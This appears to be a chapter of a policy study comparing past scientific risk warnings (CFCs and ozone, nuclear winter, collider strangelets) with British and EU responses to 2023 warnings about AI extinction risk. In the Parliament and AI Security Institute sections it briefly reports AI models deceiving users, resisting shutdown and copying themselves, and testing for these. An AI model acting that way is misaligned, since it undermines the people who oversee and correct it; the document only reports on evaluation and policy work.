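In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone overhead, people would get more skin cancer.

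Nobody had measured the ozone loss that Molina and Rowland predicted. They had laboratory chemistry, a plausible pathway, and measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued, and their estimates rose and then fell: about 7% in 1976, over 16% in 1979, between 5% and 9% in 1982, and between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, said in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health, and insisted that no such evidence existed.

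The United States nonetheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, as a few other countries did. Members of the European Community, where Britain and France had large producers, accepted only a limit on production capacity and a modest cut in aerosol use. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than 30%. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. The diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol agreed not to consider the ozone hole until scientists had explained it. In September 1987 they promised to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. About two weeks after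 the signing, scientists who had flown instruments into the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was the cause. An expert panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere in March 1988, and DuPont said within days that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

Scholars disagree about what moved them. In his study of the case, Haas credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in the United Nations Environment Programme and several US agencies. They won over the American government, which then pressed the others, and they helped persuade DuPont. Britain and France, where such people had less influence, held out longer, which supports his account. But American producers expected Congress or the courts to restrict them at home and wanted foreign competitors under the same rules, while British and French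 producers did not fear such restrictions at home. Haas's theory and a theory based on commercial interests therefore predict the same pattern.

Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that scientists led the policy response, since many of them avoided recommending any policy. In her account, analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency were decisive because they changed the question. Instead of arguing about how much ozone would be lost, on which the models disagreed, they asked how far countries must cut emissions to stop chlorine from accumulating, which was easy to work out. She also thinks the ozone hole influenced the negotiators, even though they had agreed to ignore it, by making delay feel reckless.

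Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the ozone hole less weight. He argues that for ten years individual findings changed few minds because each side could cite its own. A large international assessment, published in 1986 by the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and others, made the basic science much harder to dispute, and a handful of American officials then took the lead by demanding cuts of up to 95%. After the Montreal Protocol, panels that included industry engineers kept finding that companies could replace CFCs faster than they had claimed, and governments tightened the treaty in response.

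Parson's explanation fits the dates best. Predicted ozone losses were shrinking until 1984, so alarming forecasts can't be why talks revived, and the Americans had settled on deep cuts nearly a year before anyone could say what caused the hole. Nobody can rule out Litfin's point about mood, however, because the officials had all seen pictures of the hole by then. From 1988 the evidence, the commercial interest in selling substitutes, and public concern all favoured stricter rules. This is one reason the case is so popular, but it also makes it hard to use the case to tell which explanation is right.

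The original assessment has held up. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995 with Paul Crutzen, who also studied ozone chemistry. The treaty's scientific advisers expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close in about 2066.

### Nuclear winter

Crutzen also contributed to the warning about nuclear war. In 1982 he and John Birks calculated that burning forests and cities would fill the air with smoke and block much of the sunlight. When Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist in Los Angeles, read their study, he realised that the ground would lose heat as well as light. He joined the astronomer Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists to work out how much colder it would get, and he coined the term "nuclear winter", as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) recounts. They published their results in *Science* in December 1983, projecting that a wide range of nuclear wars would bring the interiors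 of continents to about −25 °C. Even a war of 100 megatons, a small fraction of the arsenals, might do this if the bombs fell on cities.

"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (Turco et al., 1983) used a simple model, a single column of air with no winds and no oceans to carry heat to the land. Its figure for how much smoke cities would produce was also a guess. Sagan, a co-author, still presented the results in the mass-market magazine *Parade* and at a conference in Washington, weeks before the paper came out. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) concluded that the nuclear powers should quickly reduce their arsenals from more than 50,000 warheads to fewer than 1,000.

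Carl Sagan's fame brought nuclear winter wide attention, but it also tied the science to a cause. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog article, collects reactions from scientists who felt he had gone too far. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

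Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, did more damage to the nuclear winter theory because they were climate modellers who took the problem seriously. Their three-dimensional model included winds and the warmth of the oceans, and it predicted much milder cooling, closer to a sudden autumn than an Arctic winter. They judged the apocalyptic version extremely unlikely but still thought the disruption of harvests could be grave. That November, Russell Seitz dismissed the theory in the *Wall Street Journal*. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) took as its epigraph Sagan's own opening sentence, that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than others.

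Seitz was premature, because nobody had established that the effect was small either. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), published in *Nature* in the same month, finds that the published estimates for the smoke allow anything from comparatively minor to massive effects on the climate. Researchers from the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department were still trying to narrow this range by burning 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flying aircraft through the smoke to measure how much light it blocked (Science Musings, 1986).

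The effect on policy is hard to find. The US government noticed the assessment and in a sense accepted it. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, complains in a sceptical article that the Defense Department spent millions of dollars on reports that accepted nuclear winter rather uncritically. In 1985 the department told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but very uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which were already US policy. Sagan had drawn the opposite lesson from the same science. On the Soviet side, Mikhail Gorbachev told a journalist in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act. He did sign large arms cuts, but he also had a failing economy, and he was speaking long afterwards, when he had nothing to lose by saying so.

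Scientists still disagree about how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that a full-scale war would cool the world by 7 to 8 °C on average, and by far more in the middle of continents. Other modellers think much less soot would rise high enough to linger. Policymakers could reasonably have dismissed nuclear winter in 1986 because of the milder estimates, and believed in it again in 2007.

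### Colliders

Physicists had considered whether an experiment might destroy the world well before the public heard of such a risk. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a later scare at a laboratory in Berkeley. Theorists had speculated that colliding nuclei might form an abnormal kind of matter, more stable than ordinary matter, that would absorb whatever it touched. In January 1978, seven scientists met for a day and a half, agreed unanimously that the accelerator was safe and recorded this in a one-page paper.

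The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory got more attention. It smashed gold nuclei together to recreate matter as it was just after the Big Bang. After *Scientific American* described the project in March 1999, anxious readers wrote in. One, Walter Wagner, asked whether the machine could make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it could not. He then volunteered that it might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. In theory, a strangelet could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but newspapers reported it. Brookhaven's director appointed Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

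In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for a catastrophe involving strange matter. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, since positive ones would repel other nuclei. Theory counted against each condition. The panel found a catastrophe "firmly excluded" on these grounds and added an argument from observation: high-energy iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. Around the same time, Arnon Dar and two colleagues at CERN, the European physics laboratory, argued that if collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into stars and destroy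 them, and astronomers would see far more stellar explosions than they do.

Such observations can't show that the risk is zero. They yield a bound, a figure that the true risk should not exceed if the assumptions are right. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked whether these bounds were low enough, in a paper that he first posted in 2000. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, takes the CERN group's main bound, 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, and multiplies it by the number of people then alive:

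2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The bound therefore allows for up to 120 expected deaths, which is an average over possible outcomes in nearly all of which nobody dies. Kent was confident that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Risk analysts generally hold that a small chance of a huge loss is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the average, so he concluded that the bound alone could not justify the experiment. The same multiplication gives more expected deaths for the more cautious bounds.

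| Bound on the risk over ten years | Chance of catastrophe, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, revised version, same assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN group, if the Earth's destruction takes up to a billion years | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| CERN group, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
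| Brookhaven panel, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

The panel had at first written that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the panel's reasoning. If the collider were certain to cause a catastrophe, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets and would almost certainly not have survived. But if the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon is one, and the Moon had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival therefore rules out a large risk but is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

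The CERN group made a different mistake. Their upper bound on the risk of disaster was 1 in 500 million a year, and they announced that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that period, the bound allows a high probability of disaster. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, compares this to telling people that they can safely keep a house for 100 years on land that floods once a century.

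Kent found more broadly that nobody had settled what level of risk would be acceptable. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, a figure his colleague Hans Bethe thought Compton had made up. In a February 2000 memo, Brookhaven staff discussed accepting any artificial risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objected that a natural danger does not entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which tolerate at most a one in a million chance a year of killing about five people. Scaled up to everyone alive, that limit is about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or about 1 in 10²² if future generations also count. He offered these numbers to start a debate and did not expect agreement on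 any of them.

Alvaro De Rújula, of the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The Brookhaven panel responded more carefully, removing the word "comfortable", saying that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and resting its case on theory. It argued that anyone free to assume any physics can escape every bound, and that the assumptions that defeat the bounds don't make a catastrophe more likely. Kapusta adds that the odds concern whether the laws of nature allow the disaster at all. If they forbid it, the machine could run forever without causing it, whereas somebody eventually wins a lottery.

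Kapusta is right about what the number means, but this doesn't affect Kent's multiplication, which works the same whether the uncertainty lies in the laws of nature or in chance in each collision. The panel's reply is stronger, because Kent expressly left aside whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient without the bounds. If they were, the collider was safe regardless of what can be inferred from the Moon's survival. Kent did show that the calculation Brookhaven used to reassure the public didn't justify its claim of safety.

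Richard Posner, a federal judge, attacked the panel's composition because all four members either planned to work on the collider or wanted its results for their own research. Kapusta replies that physicists enjoy demolishing one another's work, and the panel and the CERN group did criticize each other's arguments. The CERN group pointed out that the panel's argument would fail if strangelets broke up as they hit the Moon, and the panel noted that the CERN group's would fail if strangelets decayed before they reached a star. But the CERN group was no more disinterested than the panel, since its laboratory was planning similar collisions. As a remedy, Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, had proposed appointing one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous, but Brookhaven did not adopt his proposal.

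The US government never obtained an independent judgement. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory and regulates its own research, and Wagner's two lawsuits failed without a court examining the risk. Kent understood that officials had approved the collider's start partly because of the first report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven didn't ask them to reconsider after the revision, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

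The collider started in the summer of 2000 and made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The panel had assumed 200 billion gold collisions over ten years, but the machine ran for 25 years and produced more than 300 trillion collisions of all kinds (WSHU, 2026). Johnson found no new safety assessment by 2016, although the laboratory had upgraded the machine and begun colliding other elements, including uranium. Almost all physicists think the panel reached the right answer. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence for this than it seems, partly because a strangelet might take years to do visible damage and partly because nobody would be here to record the Earth's destruction.

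### The four cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Nuclear winter | RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the risk | Leading biologists, about their own work | Two university chemists | Atmospheric scientists, with Sagan as their public face | A magazine reader, then a prominent physicist who thought it implausible |
| Evidence at the time | Almost none | Laboratory chemistry and models, then measured losses from 1985 | A simple climate model and rough guesses about smoke | Theory and observation, both against the danger |
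| Who judged it | A meeting of scientists, then the NIH | National academies, then an international assessment | Academies, the Defense Department and rival modellers | Four physicists whom the laboratory chose |
| What governments did | Imposed rules on research they paid for | Halved the use of CFCs by treaty, then phased them out | Paid for studies and kept their strategies | Let the collider run |
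| How the assessment looks now | Overstated the danger | Correct | Serious cooling is plausible, its size disputed | Safe in almost every physicist's view, but the first risk claims were wrong |

The strength of the evidence does not by itself explain how far governments went, and the scientists' standing explains little more. The NIH wrote rules for recombinant DNA when there was hardly any evidence of harm, and the United States banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Governments did much less about nuclear winter, although Sagan and his colleagues had at least a model of it. Sagan was the best-known scientist in the four cases and changed policy least, while few officials had probably heard of Molina or Rowland when they warned about CFCs in 1974.

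How much people had to give up to act on a warning fits the outcomes better. The NIH guidelines delayed some experiments, and spray-can makers already had other propellants. The superpowers would have had to give up most of the weapons on which their defence rested to act on nuclear winter as Sagan wished, and the Department of Energy would have had to abandon a finished machine to act on the strangelet scare. Agreement among specialists also fits the outcomes, since governments followed the experts when they were largely united, whether they urged caution, as with recombinant DNA, or dismissed the danger, as at Brookhaven. When climate modellers disagreed over nuclear winter, each government kept the policy it preferred, much as Haas would expect.

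The experts who judged these risks also influenced what counted as a risk. At Asilomar, biologists considered whether bacteria might escape but left out eugenics and weapons. Physicists at Brookhaven considered whether strangelets could exist, but not how small a chance of extinction the public would tolerate. Officials now face that question with AI.

### What case histories cannot show

Cost and expert unity could both explain the outcomes of these cases, but four cases are too few to rule out the other explanations. The cases also influenced one another. *Trust in Science* finds that scientists who debated the gene-editing tool CRISPR followed much the same steps as Berg's group, from informal talks to a published call for a ban and then a conference. When governments set up the United Nations' climate panel in 1988, they had the ozone assessments as a recent example. If people copy an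 earlier success, a second success is weaker evidence that the method works.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, since historians, like the scholars of epistemic communities, seldom study warnings that had no effect. The 1978 Berkeley committee could easily have been missed. When Kapusta asked the laboratory director's office for its report, the staff searched but found no official record of it, and he got a copy from a colleague. Other committees may have dismissed a danger just as quietly, rightly or wrongly, and researchers cannot compare cases they don't know about.

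Hindsight affects how people judge even the cases that survive. Because the ozone hole appeared, DuPont's demand for better evidence in 1975 looks like obstruction. If ozone losses had stayed at the 2% to 4% that the Academy expected in 1984, historians might now praise the company's patience and treat the spray-can ban as a panic. Many of the people who recount these cases also have a position to defend. Kapusta is a nuclear physicist, Johnson wants courts to review dangerous experiments, and Haas used the ozone case to support his own theory. A fairer test would start from a list of warnings, including unremarkable ones, compiled before their outcomes were known, and follow each for decades.

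## How the warnings were received in Britain and the European Union

Nobody yet knows whether the experts who warned about AI in 2023 were right, so hindsight can't distort the record of how governments received their warnings. Officials' speeches, press releases and laws also have dates, which helps distinguish the warnings that influenced officials from the ones they cited afterwards.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

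On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks governments to impose a moratorium if the companies do not pause. It also calls for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

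On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He worried about convincing fake images, lost jobs and "bad actors" as well as about controlling AI. Like the biologists who asked for a halt to their own experiments in 1974, he gave something up to speak, and critics couldn't easily accuse him of protecting an employer.

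On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people from the AI field had signed.

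Signing this sentence committed people to much less than signing the pause letter. The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. The organisers kept it short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would "open up discussion".

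### How the sentence reached heads of government

The President of the European Commission, von der Leyen (2023), read the whole sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September in her annual State of the Union address. She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, and did not herself argue that extinction was possible. She then called for a global panel on AI modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers.

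Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023 but handled it more carefully (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He gave two reasons for acting anyway: the harm would be very serious, and many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning about it.

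Both leaders relied on the signatories' standing, although Sunak could also draw on an official analysis of AI risks, which he published that day and which included an assessment by the intelligence services. Both speeches repeated word for word the request that committed nobody to anything, but neither repeated the demand for a pause, which would have burdened companies and governments most. In the historical cases, too, governments went further when acting on a warning required little of them.

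### The critics whom leaders did not quote

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. In their view, if the signatories thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, then inequality and abuses by governments and companies were more urgent. The three also called the signatories a "power list". They argued that the company leaders who signed stood to gain from regulation that entrenched them, and that people who had pointed to large-scale harms from AI for years had never received as much attention.

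The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Within days, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors publicly rejected the letter because they thought it drew attention to hypothetical minds and away from what companies were already doing. Neither Sunak nor von der Leyen quoted the four researchers.

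Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, goes further and treats the warnings as a tactic. He argues that tobacco companies asked for more research into present harms, whereas AI companies talk about future ones, which makes present harms look small and the companies look indispensable. He notes that Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, and that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules moments after quoting the extinction sentence. But in the same speech she also asked Parliament to adopt the EU's binding AI law as soon as possible. Kayser-Bril more or less concedes that he has no evidence of a plan, and he attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic without mentioning the academics who signed it. His argument that future risks distract from present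 harms is stronger than his account of the companies' motives. Even so, von der Leyen also mentioned disinformation and threats to privacy, and the British prime minister mentioned fraud and cyberattacks.

### How Downing Street changed its mind

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that planned no new law and dealt with existential risk only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later, so it cannot have started Downing Street's change of position, though Sunak later quoted it.

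Other events had alarmed people that spring. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the white paper came out, the pause letter had then made headlines, and Hinton had resigned. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* that a race towards "God-like AI" might destroy the human race. Two months later Sunak put him in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit with £100 million. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and would have the same freedom to decide quickly that ministers had given the Vaccine Taskforce during the pandemic. Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

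The government originally wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. Hogarth turned it towards safety and recruited people who shared his concern, including Bengio as an adviser and David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who studies extinction risk. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, represented Sunak in preparing an international summit. Several of these advisers and the taskforce's partners had ties, some financial, to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, gave Sunak's AI advisers a paper on regulating "frontier" models, which it had written with academics and staff of leading AI companies. By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, but the government hadn't adopted the paper's idea of licensing the models.

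Critics saw the government's response as a case of policy capture. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said the taskforce prioritised industry's views when it should have listened to the communities AI affects. A government spokesperson disputed that the movement had shaped its policy. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk attributed the government's interest to changes in the world. He said think tanks like his had petitioned the government about such risks for years, and he doubted they had become any better at it.

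Belfield has an interest in that answer, but the dates support him. The public alarm that followed GPT-4's release can explain why ministers started listening between March and May of 2023. The lobby can't explain that by itself, because it had existed for years, but it helps explain whom they listened to. When Sunak wanted people who understood extreme risks, Hogarth, Clifford and the think tanks were nearby with arguments they had already worked out, much as in Kingdon's account of policy windows.

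### Bletchley and the institute

Sunak announced his summit in June 2023, when policymakers were "in a state of panic" about the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023) reported that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

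At a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They promised to cooperate on research but accepted no legal duties. Governments at the summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

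Sunak created the AI Safety Institute out of the taskforce. He argued that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models, but he refused "to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. The institute would therefore examine models that companies voluntarily gave it access to. He wanted it to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

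Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, its chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had also studied how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases, as Sunak had asked. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited national security and crime to justify the institute's work, and told MPs that the government's plans for AI-led growth depended on mitigating the risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

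The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. In a Lords exchange of February 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government's spokesperson said that the institute tested frontier models for deception and for the ability to copy themselves without human help, and that it had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months. The renaming is the best British evidence for the charge that extreme risks crowded out present ones, because ministers dropped bias from the institute's remit. But they dropped it in favour of security in general, which covers hacking and terrorism as much as loss of control.

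### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. It asked each of them to support a short public statement, which opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority. ControlAI was using the sentence of May 2023, and the standing of the people who signed it, to try to persuade legislators.

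The MPs and parliamentary staff who first saw the campaigners' text all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed it. The staff member who leads the campaign had by then given over 140 briefings and had also briefed the prime minister's office.

Her account is a practitioner's case report, and its details are often more useful than its totals. MPs have perhaps two to five staff and no time for technical papers. Many were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. She had expected an MP's party to matter a great deal, but having a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology affected the conversation more. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem,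 she began raising practical next steps earlier. The campaign sought a public statement of concern before it pressed for a prohibition.

The report can't show that the briefings caused the signatures. ControlAI counted its own successes and had no comparison group of similar MPs whom it did not approach. Those who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic, and members were also reading about new AI models over the same 17 months. ControlAI could have learned more by choosing at random whom to approach first, then checking whether that group spoke up sooner. The 100 signatures amount to about 7% of the roughly 1,400 members of both Houses, and each is a nonbinding public endorsement. The failed prediction is more informative, because it shows that people who worked in Parliament every day misjudged what their colleagues would say in public.

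### Pressure for a British law

Ministers resisted legislation for most of 2026. In a written answer in April, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under this approach, a health regulator oversees AI in hospitals, a financial regulator oversees AI in banks, and nobody licenses the model itself. Narayan repeated this position in the Commons in May (exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief). The MP who spoke after him cited warnings from scientists and Nobel laureates that AI could pose existential risks.

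Andy Burnham's new government created another AI taskforce in July 2026. Like Hogarth's, it took the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, but its job was to spread AI through public services and the economy. In the same announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the government moved the AI Security Institute into the prime minister's department.

The Hugging Face break-in, also in July, gave advocates of a law a new argument. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (UK Parliament, 2026), a parliamentary committee asked Narayan what the break-in meant for Britain's safety framework. The government's AI update of 7 September contained no frontier AI bill. The next day a backbench MP, Alex Sobel, was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would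 not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to change his mind, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, answered in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan had announced no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece of 24 October, describes a firmer step. The government had added a clause to its proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Smith writes, giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world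 and test their systems. If Smith reads the clause correctly, it would fill one of the ten gaps that MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include the lack of any statutory right of access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to stop a dangerous system.

Burnham went further in his statements than any of his predecessors. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" because AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans for a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree in 2027, based on the principle that humans must always retain control. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google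 DeepMind two days earlier, much as Sunak had met them in 2023.

Sunak had quoted a statement by scientists and executives, whereas Burnham cited the government's own institute and asked it to publish the letter in which it had briefed him. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he said the institute thought AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though it was not certain of this. This fits well with Jasanoff's account of Britain, in which officials trust experienced people with a record of public service. It is harder to say what persuaded him. He had three years of the institute's tests to draw on, but he also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some services offline the week before.

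### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the warnings. The draft sorted AI by use, classing software that screens job applicants as high-risk but not spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because their makers can't know what people will do with them. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover these models, and member states began adding them to the text in 2022. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter. They thought parts of it needlessly alarmist but shared its main concern, and they called for a world summit. That June, the Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

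In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up that binding rules might burden, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Negotiators compromised in December by placing light duties on most of these models and heavier duties on those with "systemic risk".

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the number of people the models reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by simulated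 attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Loss of control appears in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, rather than in that definition. There, legislators noted that international approaches had drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed about five weeks before the deal on the Act, at a summit hosted by Britain, which had declined to legislate. The recital also mentions models "self-replicating", a phrase from a code of conduct that the G7 governments had published two days before the summit.

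The recitals of the EU's AI Act impose no duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out what companies should do to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

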